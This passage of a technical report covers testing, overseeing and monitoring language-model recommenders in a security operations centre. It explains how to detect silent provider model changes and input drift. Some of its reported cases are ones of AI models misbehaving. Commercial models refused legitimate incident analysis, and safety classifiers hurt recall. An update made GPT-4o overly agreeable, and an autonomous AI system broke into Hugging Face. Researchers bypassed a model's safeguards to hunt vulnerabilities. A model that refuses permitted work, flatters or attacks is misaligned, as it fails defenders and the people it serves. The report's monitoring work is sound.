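Mezzi and colleagues ran each prompt ten times with a fixed random seed and the temperature set to zero, which should make a model choose its most likely next word every time. The scores still varied. Their 5th-to-95th-percentile intervals were up to 0.02 wide when the models extracted facts from a report and up to 0.06 wide when they answered largely from memory. The widest interval, from 0.19 to 0.25, was in Gemini's recall for the vulnerabilities that particular groups had exploited.

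These intervals are for overall scores, and individual answers can vary more. If one case changes from right to wrong and another from wrong to right, the total stays the same. The SOC should therefore save the result of every run for every case.

Repeated runs also reveal attacks that the recommender usually, but not always, escalates. If it escalates an attack nine times out of ten, one run has a 10% chance of revealing the weakness, five runs have a 41% chance, and ten runs have a 65% chance. In live use the recommender normally gets one try at each alert, so an attack that it escalates in seven runs out of ten should count as 0.7 of a detection, not 1, in the estimate of recall. For the most dangerous attacks, the SOC may prefer to treat any miss as a failure.

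The same runs can test calibration. Mezzi and colleagues measured the expected calibration error, which is roughly the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. When they added examples to the prompt, GPT-4o extracted vulnerabilities more accurately (its F1 score rose from 0.76 to 0.82), but its calibration error also rose, from 0.28 to 0.35. The two tests may not have covered exactly the same reports, but the results suggest that changing a prompt can improve a model's answers while making its confidence less reliable. A SOC that closes alerts above a confidence cut-off should therefore check the cut-off again whenever it changes the prompt.

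### Separate limits for missed attacks and false alarms

Chen and colleagues measured triage recall between 0.91 and 1.00 and precision between 0.27 and 0.40 across four models and two input lengths. The models found nearly all the relevant articles but also accepted many irrelevant ones. The published percentages for short descriptions correspond to the counts below, assuming the test used all 488 articles in the triage set.

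| System | Relevant articles missed, of 99 | Irrelevant articles accepted, of 389 | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 1 | 175 | 64% |
| o3-mini | 9 | 136 | 70% |
| Rejecting everything | 99 | 0 | 80% |

o3-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-4o, although it misses nine times as many relevant articles. A system that rejected every article would have higher accuracy than both. These were news articles and reports, not alerts, and accepting an irrelevant article may waste only a few minutes of an analyst's time. But ranking models by accuracy would be just as misleading for alerts, because harmless alerts outnumber attacks by even more than irrelevant articles outnumber relevant ones.

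The SOC therefore needs a minimum recall and a maximum false alarm rate. In the invented SOC, the maximum depends on how many alerts staff can review, which is 500 a day. If 19 of these are attacks, at most 481 can be false alarms, or 24% of the 1,980 harmless alerts. The current false alarm rate is 19%. A test on 500 ordinary harmless alerts would place it between roughly 16% and 23%, which is just accurate enough to show that staff can review the whole queue.

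The SOC should set a minimum recall for each type of attack. In the earlier example, the recommender had an overall recall of 95% but caught only three quarters of token thefts. With a separate minimum of 90% for token theft, the SOC would have seen the problem before attackers changed their methods. The minimum should be higher for attacks that do severe damage quickly. If the recommender can't meet the minimum for one type of attack, the SOC can send every alert of that type to a person and use the recommender for the rest.

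### How many attacks to test

If the recommender's true recall for a type of attack is r, and the test cases are independent, the chance that it escalates n attacks without a miss is rⁿ. With a recall of 95%, the chance of escalating 59 in a row is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048

or just under 5%. A recommender with lower recall would be even less likely to do it. If the recommender escalates all 59, the SOC can therefore claim a recall of at least 95% with 95% confidence. To support a recall of at least 90%, 29 attacks without a miss are enough, because 0.90²⁹ is about 0.047. A claim of 99% would take 299.

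A test that allows no misses is hard even for good systems. A recommender with a true recall of 99% would fail a 59-attack test about 45% of the time. With 93 attacks, the SOC can allow one miss and still claim 95% recall with the same confidence. The same recommender would pass that test about 76% of the time. The SOC has to choose the number of cases and permitted misses beforehand. If it keeps adding cases after each miss until the result looks acceptable, a bad system has a much better chance of passing.

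The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and representative, but security cases often aren't. Suppose the 59 attacks came from only ten phishing campaigns, each with several near-identical messages. If the recommender treats all the messages in a campaign alike, the SOC has in effect tested ten attacks, which would support a recall of only 74%. Running the same 59 attacks ten times measures how consistent the answers are, but doesn't provide 590 cases.

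Cases are representative if they resemble the attacks the recommender will face. ModernBERT's good results on known attack families gave no indication that it would have trouble with path traversal. The 59-attack result likewise applies only to the attack types and period its cases came from, and it becomes weaker evidence as attackers change their methods.

Some SOCs see too few attacks to collect 59 quickly. The invented SOC gets four token thefts a day and could collect 59 in about fifteen days if it finds them all. A SOC with one attack every five days, the lower base rate from the earlier survey, would need nearly ten months to collect 59 attacks of any type. It will have to rely on exercises and on cases from other organisations, even though these match its own systems less closely.

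### What to record with each test

A reference-set score is useful later only if the SOC knows exactly which system produced it. Along with the date and the individual results, it should save:

- The model's exact version, and not only a product name that the provider can attach to a newer model, plus settings such as temperature.
- The full prompt, including hidden instructions, examples and uploaded guidelines.
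- A copy of the retrieval index, or at least a list of its documents and their dates, and the search settings.
- The tools that the recommender can use, such as a sign-in log search or a password reset, and its permissions for each.
- The thresholds for closing, escalating or acting on an alert.

Some vendors won't disclose all of this. The SOC should record those gaps too, because it can't rule out a change in a component it can't see.

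### Who can stop the model, and what the provider owes

Somebody on every shift needs the authority to switch the model off without a manager's approval. The SOC should name that role in writing and decide who can switch the model back on. It also has to define "off", because closing the chat panel may leave the recommender closing alerts in the background. Switching the model off should stop automatic closures, remove its permission to act and send incoming alerts to people or fixed rules.

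The contract should require notice before the provider changes the model, its safeguards or its serving software. Notice helps most if the old version stays available long enough for the SOC to rerun its reference set on the new one. A provider may have to fix a security hole immediately, in which case the SOC can ask for same-day notice. Many vendors build their products on another company's model, so a vendor can only promise notice if its own supplier does the same.

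The SOC also needs access to logs that record, for each recommendation, the recommender's inputs, the documents it retrieved, its output, its confidence, its version and what happened next. Intruders can go undetected for months, so the logs must last long enough for the SOC to re-examine alerts that the recommender closed months earlier. The contract should state whether the SOC can export the logs and keep them after it leaves the provider.

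Before relying on the model, the team should work a shift without it. The hypothetical SOC can't read all its alerts, so it must arrange staff and decide in advance which alerts people will read first and which fixed rules will handle. A trial shift may also reveal practical problems, such as an analyst who no longer has access to the original logs because the model always fetched them.

### Duties under EU law

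The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, makes several of these preparations compulsory, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, override its output and stop it. Article 15 requires the system to be appropriately accurate throughout its life and the instructions for use to state its accuracy. If the system keeps learning after release, the provider must also limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs, like the loop that past verdicts can create.

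Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must follow the instructions, monitor the system and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must retain the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

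These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed Articles 14, 15 and 26 without changing their wording. The articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I.

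A system already on the market by then comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The provision doesn't specify whether replacing the language model inside a recommender counts as a significant change.

Most security recommenders probably won't be high-risk. The infrastructure category covers "safety components", and under Recital 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* guidance gives the example of an AI system that monitors an energy grid's communication networks and alerts security staff to possible intrusions. The Commission does not consider this system high-risk and notes that it operates independently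 of the technology that controls the physical grid.

The boundary of the high-risk category is less clear for a recommender that can influence physical equipment. The Commission treats a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load, stability or shutdown, but not if it detects anomalies for a human operator to check. Small differences in purpose may therefore matter.

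The 2026 amendments define a safety component partly by whether its failure endangers people or property. A tool that can disconnect a substation's control server might meet that definition even if the vendor sells it for cybersecurity, although Recital 55 supports the opposite reading. A tool that scores employees' behaviour to find insider threats could also be high-risk, under a separate Annex III heading that covers worker monitoring.

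The European Commission's examples don't settle such cases. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Article 4 of the AI Act already applies to any organisation that uses a recommender in the EU. It requires providers and deployers to take measures that support their staff's AI literacy, meaning the knowledge to use such systems sensibly, but the amended version doesn't oblige them to guarantee any particular level. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the law also covers providers outside the EU that sell into it. Other laws may also apply, such as the NIS2 Directive, which requires many essential services to manage incidents, business continuity and supplier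 risks whether or not they use AI.

If a recommender is high-risk, the law will also require its provider and the suppliers of its model or tools to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The provider must maintain a plan for monitoring the system after its release. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* reports that the Commission has to publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027. An ordinary SOC can't rely on these rules, but it can ask for similar contract terms.

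### Voluntary guidance from NIST and CISA

The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has many similar provisions but is not limited to high-risk systems. It recommends monitoring AI systems in use and assigning responsibility for disengaging or deactivating any whose performance no longer fits their intended use. This responsibility is close to the named switch-off role, but the framework does not set a minimum recall or number of test cases.

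In December 2025, NIST also released a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile. The draft applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to the protection of AI systems, the use of AI in defence, and attacks that use AI. A security recommender falls under the first two, since attackers may try to manipulate it and it defends the organisation.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), Australia's cyber security centre and partner agencies in other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* the same month. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment, such as pumps and power lines. The agencies advise operators to test AI continuously, demand openness from vendors about AI in their products, keep people responsible for safety decisions and make sure equipment can fail safely.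 They are particularly wary of letting language models make safety decisions. A SOC that protects a water plant therefore has good reason to let the recommender flag a suspicious command but let the plant's operators decide whether to stop a pump.

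## Detecting that the provider has changed the model

Even if the contract requires notice, a SOC may not hear about every change. The provider may consider a change too small to announce, or may not know that it has made one. The SOC can check by sending the hosted model the same input repeatedly and testing whether the output has shifted. The cheapest tests cost a few dollars a year or less. They can show that something changed, but the SOC needs to test the model on security cases to find out whether its advice got worse.

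### What can change under a fixed name

The provider decides what answers requests sent to a model name such as gpt-4o. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists parts that can change while the name stays the same, including the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the system prompt (instructions the provider adds before the customer's own), the classifiers that block misuse, the serving software, the hardware, and the routing that picks a server for each request.

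In April 2025, a change to GPT-4o's weights made the model unusually agreeable, but its name stayed the same. OpenAI said the training update had given too much importance to users' short-term approval, and reversed it within four days. In a SOC, such a model might have agreed too readily with an analyst who suggested that an alert was harmless.

A provider can change a system prompt without retraining the model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* cites three 2025 incidents in which altered system prompts reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025). xAI blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

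Some providers offer dated names, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, for fixed versions of a model. The plain name gpt-4o is an alias that the provider can point at a newer version, so a SOC that uses it has in effect agreed to updates in advance.

Research on changing chat models dates to at least 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared earlier and later releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, several months apart. According to *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025), they found that performance had improved on some tasks and got worse on others. Chauvin and colleagues point out that these were openly different versions. So the study is early evidence that an update can make a model worse at some tasks, but not that providers change models without notice.

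### Anthropic's faults in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail how faults in serving systems can make answers worse. The first was a routing fault that, from 5 August 2025, sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which peaked at 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

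Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so one analyst could have received poor answers throughout a conversation while a colleague using the same tool noticed nothing. Customers using the model through Amazon Bedrock were much less affected, with a peak of 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

Between 25 August and 2 September, the second fault put Thai or Chinese characters in some English answers and obvious syntax errors in some code. A security team would probably have noticed a search query that failed to run or stray characters in an incident summary.

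The third fault involved numerical precision, the number of digits the hardware keeps in each calculation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates with probabilities. Anthropic's software calculated some of these probabilities with 16-bit numbers and others with more precise 32-bit numbers. The two parts of the software could identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token sometimes dropped out of the list.

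Anthropic had worked around this problem in December 2024. In late August 2025 it replaced the workaround with a proper fix, which exposed a separate bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The same prompt could then work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug only for Claude Haiku 3.5 but thought it might have affected some requests to two other models. If a recommender gives "escalate" a probability of 97% and "close" 3%, losing the most likely token would make it recommend "close", and that output would look like any other recommendation.

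Customers began to complain in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its own evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on Anthropic's status page, reported on 12 September that the company had found the causes. The full explanation followed on 17 September, six weeks after the first fault began.

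Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had similar trouble in spring 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers, because some users were waiting too long. It reversed this on 7 April, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt to make answers shorter. This hurt the quality of the code, and Anthropic removed the instruction four days later.

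Anthropic said that the API was not affected. A SOC with its own recommender on the API should therefore have seen no difference, but one that wrote detection scripts in Claude Code may have got worse scripts. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had been using different builds from the public, and that its tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality from the prompt changes. A SOC shouldn't assume the provider will notice a small decline first.

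### Fingerprints supplied by the provider

OpenAI's older Completions interface returns a system_fingerprint field with each answer. The field identifies the configuration that handled the request, and OpenAI has advised developers to treat a new value as a sign that the system has changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether the field could reliably identify a system. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 fingerprints, 11,600 for each of six model names. Each measurement consisted of 100 identical requests at temperature zero with a fixed seed. All requests came from one account and one IP address, so any variation should have come from OpenAI's side.

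| Model name | Distinct fingerprints | Share of the commonest |
|---|---:|---:|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 37 | 18.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 77 | 14.8% |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 129 | 10.2% |
| gpt-4o | 137 | 10.4% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 163 | 8.4% |
| gpt-4.1 | 223 | 7.2% |

Even the most stable model name had 37 fingerprints, and two of its responses picked at random would have different fingerprints at least 81% of the time. An alarm that went off whenever the fingerprint changed would therefore go off almost constantly.

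These metadata changes don't prove that the models behaved differently. OpenAI hasn't publicly documented exactly what the fingerprint field covers, and two fingerprints could stand for two groups of servers that run the same weights and give the same answers. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that a dated model name doesn't fix the whole configuration, which seems right, but a SOC mostly needs to know whether the configuration affects its alerts.

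A SOC could still have used the field to notice when an alias switched to a different version, by comparing the alias's fingerprints with those of the dated versions. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 of its 137 fingerprints with the August 2024 version and none with the other two dated versions, which fits OpenAI's documentation of which version the alias pointed to. However, OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and its newer Responses interface doesn't include it.

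### Log-probability tracking

A more direct test is to check the probabilities the model assigns to possible first tokens. Some APIs return the natural logarithm of the probability for each of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens. A probability of 50% has a log probability of about −0.69, and a probability of 5% has one of about −3.0.

These numbers fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the mix of requests slightly affects the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different hardware. A SOC therefore has to compare averages over many responses instead of two single responses.

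Chauvin and colleagues do this with the shortest possible prompt, the letter "x", and ask for one token in return. They send it N times in each of two periods. If a token appears in some responses but is missing from the list in another, they give it the lowest log probability in that other list, since its true value can't be higher. They then average each token's log probability within each period and calculate

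S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ is the average for token i in the first period, b̄ᵢ is its average in the second, and n is the number of different tokens seen. S is zero if the averages match exactly, and grows as they move apart.

They use a permutation test to decide whether S is larger than chance would produce. They pool the responses from both periods, split them at random into two groups of N, and recalculate S. They repeat this many times. If the model hasn't changed, the real division into periods is no different from a random one, so the real S should be typical of the values from the random splits. The p-value is the share of random splits with an S at least as large as the real one.

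Suppose a single token has log probabilities of −1.00, −1.01 and −1.02 in the first period and −1.10, −1.11 and −1.12 in the second. S is 0.10. There are 20 ways to divide the six responses into two groups of three, and only two of them (the real division and its mirror image) give a difference that large. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10, which is weak evidence even though the values from the two periods don't overlap. With ten responses in each period there are 184,756 possible divisions, so the same lack of overlap would give a p-value of about 0.00001, which is very strong evidence.

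The researchers tested the method on 290 altered copies of five small open models (0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters). Some alterations were drastic and others were tiny, such as one extra training step on a single example. The researchers measured the method's performance by AUC, which is the chance that comparing the original with an altered copy produces a higher score than comparing the original with itself. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

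| Test | What it compares | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of the first token after "x" | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | Accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 50-token answers to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs assume one round of requests an hour at GPT-4.1's prices. The confidence intervals for log-probability tracking (0.864 to 0.958) and the algebra questions (0.802 to 0.944) overlap, so log-probability tracking may not be much more accurate overall, but it is over 2,000 times cheaper. It was also far more sensitive to some kinds of damage. It reliably detected the removal of about 0.1% of a model's weights, whereas the algebra questions did so only when about 6% were removed, and Model Equality Testing only when half were. All three tests had trouble detecting LoRA, a common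 retraining method that changes the weights very little.

Chauvin and colleagues also followed 189 live endpoints, each a single model served by a single provider, for over four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them to open-weight models, which anyone can download and host. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

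The live alarms used a much stricter rule than the permutation test. At a 5% significance level, an hourly test would produce about 438 false alarms a year on each endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues instead compared neighbouring blocks of 24 responses and reported a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means that token probabilities rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so the live system would have missed many subtle changes. The benchmark's AUC doesn't apply to the live alarms, and nobody has confirmed most of the 37 changes.

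None of the 37 was on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included gpt-4o-2024-08-06. That model name later returned 129 fingerprints in two months. The two studies covered different periods, but together they suggest that most fingerprint changes have little effect on the output.

The main limitation of log-probability tracking is access to the log probabilities. Only 164 (23%) of the 710 endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that offers many providers' models, returned them. A SOC that buys a finished security product probably can't see them at all. Providers can also restrict access later. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which blocked one-token requests there but not on OpenAI's own API.

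### Tests that need only the text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that needs no log probabilities. It uses prompts, called border inputs, for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied.

If the scores of two tokens differ by Δ, the model picks the higher one with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/T))

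where T is the temperature. With a tie, each token has a 50% chance. Suppose a small update raises one score by 0.02. At a temperature of 1, its chance rises to 50.5%, which would take thousands of requests to notice. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 88%, and closer to zero the model picks that token almost every time. An ordinary prompt is useless at low temperature because one token is far ahead both before and after the update.

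To find border inputs, the tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those whose answers vary. The researchers recorded 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference, and later compared them with three new answers to each. If an input has two equally likely answers, all three new answers will match each other by chance 25% of the time, so one input isn't enough. The chance of this happening on all five inputs is about 0.1%.

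On altered copies of nine small models, the method had an AUC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method scored 0.61 at a similar cost, and reaching 0.88 with it cost $67 a year. The researchers also followed 53 live endpoints for 23 days, and eight changed. The log-probability study found a lower rate, but it used different endpoints and alarm rules, so the difference isn't evidence that providers are making changes more often.

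In a separate search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found at least one border input for between 73% and 78% of them, depending on their spending limit. They left out expensive models, so it is unclear how well the method works on the most capable ones. The method also failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the first token wasn't visible.

Dima and colleagues compare writing style instead. They had each of five older OpenAI models write thousands of invented reviews, news stories and tweets, then measured features such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary. For each feature they used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 40% of old texts but 55% of new ones fall below a certain tone score, the gap at that score is 15 percentage points.

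This approach could distinguish one model from another, but noticing a small update to the same model is harder. Testing many features also raises the risk of a false alarm. With 20 independent features and a 5% threshold for each, at least one would give a false alarm 64% of the time, so the researchers divide the threshold by the number of tests. A SOC could apply the method to incident summaries it already has, but a fixed set of inputs would be more reliable because a change in the incidents would also alter the summaries.

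### Harmless alarms and missed changes

When a provider moves a model to new hardware, its log probabilities may shift without any verdicts changing. On one endpoint in the 2025 study, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think this was probably a superficial change in how the software divides text. A change may also improve results, as when a newer GPT model raised the score of Microsoft's threat-hunting agent. Chauvin and colleagues see their test as a cheap first check that triggers a fuller investigation. For a SOC, that investigation would mean rerunning the reference set.

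The test can also miss changes. A classifier that blocks questions about exploits would probably let the test prompt "x" through, so a SOC could lose half its malware analysis without the test raising an alarm. Faults that affect only some requests are also hard to catch. If a provider misroutes 0.8% of requests at random, as in early August 2025, a test that sends one request an hour has about an 18% chance of hitting the fault on a given day, and one odd response among 24 would barely move the average.

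The SOC should therefore add fixed security prompts to the general test and send them through the same product, account and region its analysts use. If the recommender returns a probability for each alert, the SOC can track the probability directly. The weekly check of Jev with 500 unchanged web requests worked this way.

None of these tests can rule out deliberate deception, because a provider that recognises the test prompts could keep its answers to them constant while changing everything else. Ristea and Mavroudis suggest cryptographic attestation as a stronger guarantee. The provider would run the model inside protected hardware that signs each answer with a key tied to the exact weights and software, so the customer could see any change. This would require the provider's cooperation and key-management systems that don't yet exist for AI services.

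### Retired and redirected models

Providers eventually retire old models. By January 2024, OpenAI had withdrawn four of the five completion models that Dima and colleagues studied, leaving the fifth as their replacement. If a retired model's name stops working, the SOC sees errors and knows it has a problem. The larger risk is that software treats the error as "nothing found" and closes the alert.

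A redirected model name is harder to notice because requests still return answers. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a larger model. Chauvin and colleagues detected the switch with border inputs and then found it in Together's public changelog. It is the only one of their eight live detections that a provider's announcement directly confirms. A security team that didn't read the changelog would probably have seen only a change in style or in the number of escalations. A larger model may well be better, but the team's cut-offs for the old one would no longer be reliable.

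### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A provider can also withdraw a model without notice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off access for all foreign nationals. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to disable Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for every customer. Its other models stayed available.

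The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic argued that less capable models could find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic restored access on its own services the next day. Customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft did not yet have a firm date for its return.

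A SOC that had moved its recommender to Fable 5 would have lost access to the model on a Friday evening and been without it for 19 days. It would have detected the loss without a statistical test. A contract that promised notice wouldn't have helped, because Anthropic had none to pass on. The SOC could have switched to another Anthropic model, but it couldn't have used its Fable 5 test results to judge how well the replacement handled its alerts.

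### New refusals

When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When it blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

When a request to Fable 5 falls back to Opus 4.8, an analyst in a chat window would see the notice, but in an automated system it may go unread. The SOC could then attribute Opus 4.8's recommendations to Fable 5, so it should record which model answered each request and count the fallbacks.

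The overall refusal rate can be misleading because real attacks are the most likely to contain exploit code and other material that triggers a classifier. Suppose new safeguards in the invented SOC block 1% of the 1,980 harmless alerts and half of the 20 attacks. That is only about 30 refusals out of 2,000, or 1.5%, but if the software closes every alert the model refuses to assess, recall falls from 95% to about 48%. If the software sends those alerts to people instead, they fit easily into the 100 spare reviews a day. The SOC should therefore count refusals separately for confirmed attacks and treat a refusal as a reason to escalate.

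Refusals have already obstructed a real investigation. In July 2026, an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Its security team first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions with commercial language models. The models blocked the requests because the requests contained real attack commands and exploit code, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that the company says would usually take days.

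Hugging Face didn't name the providers or report that their safeguards had recently changed, so the same requests might have failed months earlier. A SOC can find out whether such requests fail before an incident by including real attack logs in its regular tests. Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat research group, also advises security teams to monitor how often models refuse their requests. It argues that the newest models have better cyber skills but tighter restrictions, and that these restrictions increasingly hinder defenders without giving them an advantage. This is a security vendor's opinion, and Talos provides no measurements of how often models refuse legitimate security work.

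## Detecting worse recommendations during daily work

A SOC has to watch live alerts, the recommendations and what analysts do with them to find out how well the recommender handles current attacks. Fixed test prompts can reveal that a provider has changed the model, but they can't show how well it handles those attacks.

These signals differ in how much they prove. A new mix of alerts shows only that the recommender is doing different work. A change in its recommendations may be the right response to that work or a sign that the recommender is getting worse. When an analyst overrules a recommendation, the analyst may be the one who is wrong. Only a case with a checked answer can confirm an error. Checking answers takes the most staff time, so it makes sense to use the weaker signals to decide which cases to check.

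### Changes in the incoming alerts

The simplest monitors compare recent alerts with alerts from a reference period when the recommender performed well. They don't require verified answers and can run every day.

For a measurement such as the number of failed sign-ins before an alert, the SOC can use the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, as in the study of writing style. The gap it measures is

D = maxₓ |F(x) − G(x)|

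where F(x) is the share of reference alerts with a value of x or less, and G(x) is the same share for recent alerts. With 2,000 alerts in each period, chance alone would produce a D above about 0.043 less than 5% of the time.

With very large samples, the test detects differences too small to matter. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the split between men and women among 100,000 bank customers moves from 50/50 to 50.5/49.5. The p-value is 0.15%, so the change is statistically significant. The test also needs values with a natural order, which categories such as alert type don't have.

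The population stability index (PSI) works for categories. Banks use it to check whether current loan applicants resemble the people whose records they used to build a credit model. The formula is

PSI = Σⱼ (sⱼ − rⱼ) · ln(sⱼ / rⱼ)

where rⱼ is the share of alerts in group j during the reference period and sⱼ is the share now. Suppose 50% of the invented SOC's alerts used to concern sign-ins, 30% email and 20% cloud services, and the shares are now 35%, 35% and 30%. Then

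PSI = (−0.15 × ln 0.70) + (0.05 × ln 1.17) + (0.10 × ln 1.50) ≈ 0.054 + 0.008 + 0.041 ≈ 0.10

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that these bands ignore the number of alerts and groups. If the reference period is long and nothing has changed, PSI still averages about (k − 1)/m for k groups and m recent alerts. That is 0.001 for three groups and 2,000 alerts, so a PSI of 0.10 is far too large to be chance. For ten groups and 50 alerts it is 0.18, which would count as a small change. PSI also becomes infinite if a new detection rule produces an alert type that never appeared in the reference period, so the SOC should group rare and new types together.

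Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, measured false alarms by drawing 30 daily batches from a census dataset that didn't change. With a PSI threshold of 0.2 and 50 records a day, the monitor raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 150 records it did so on about 12 days, and with 200 on fewer than two. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised false alarms on an average of at most 0.4 of the 30 days at any batch size. A SOC could get similar false alarms if it calculated PSI separately for a product that produces only 50 alerts a day.

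A real change in the mix may also be harmless. The extra cloud alerts in the invented SOC could come from a new service the company has started using. If the recommender catches 95% of attacks in all three groups, its recall stays at 95%. *Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (2026) reports a similar limitation in a monitor that checked the inputs to a detector of faked voices. Unfamiliar genuine recordings set off the monitor, as did fakes.

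Recall can also fall while PSI hardly changes. In the invented SOC, recall fell from 95% to 80% when attackers switched 12 of their 20 daily attacks from passwords to session tokens. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 alerts normally concern passwords and 200 concern session tokens. The switch changes these numbers to 588 and 212, which gives a PSI of about 0.0005. In the remote-support example, PSI would have been zero because the alerts looked the same and only the right answer changed.

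### Changes in the recommendations

The SOC can track the recommender's output in the same way, including the share of alerts it closes and its stated confidence, and look into any sudden jump. But the invented SOC's recommender closes 1,600 alerts a day both before and after its recall falls, so the SOC couldn't detect that fall by counting closures.

It may be more useful to record what the recommender found before it closed each alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of organising a language model's investigation on the same 1,247 alerts, letting the model search the surrounding logs before it decided. Every approach missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. When the searches returned no records, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts.

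An empty search result may only mean that the model searched in the wrong place or that a log source has stopped working. Even without knowing which closures were wrong, the SOC could count how many follow empty searches and investigate if the number rises.

Conformal evaluation measures how unusual a case looks compared with past cases that had the same answer. The SOC chooses a strangeness score, such as an alert's distance from typical harmless alerts, and calculates it for n past alerts that people have confirmed as harmless. If the model wants to close a new alert, the alert gets the value

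p = (1 + number of past alerts at least as strange) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 past alerts are at least as strange as a new one, the new alert's p-value is 0.005, and the SOC could send the alert to a person however confident the model is. A lasting increase in low p-values suggests that new alerts no longer resemble past ones. According to Kisielewicz and colleagues, the earlier research system Transcend and its successor used conformal evaluation to decide when to stop trusting a malware classifier.

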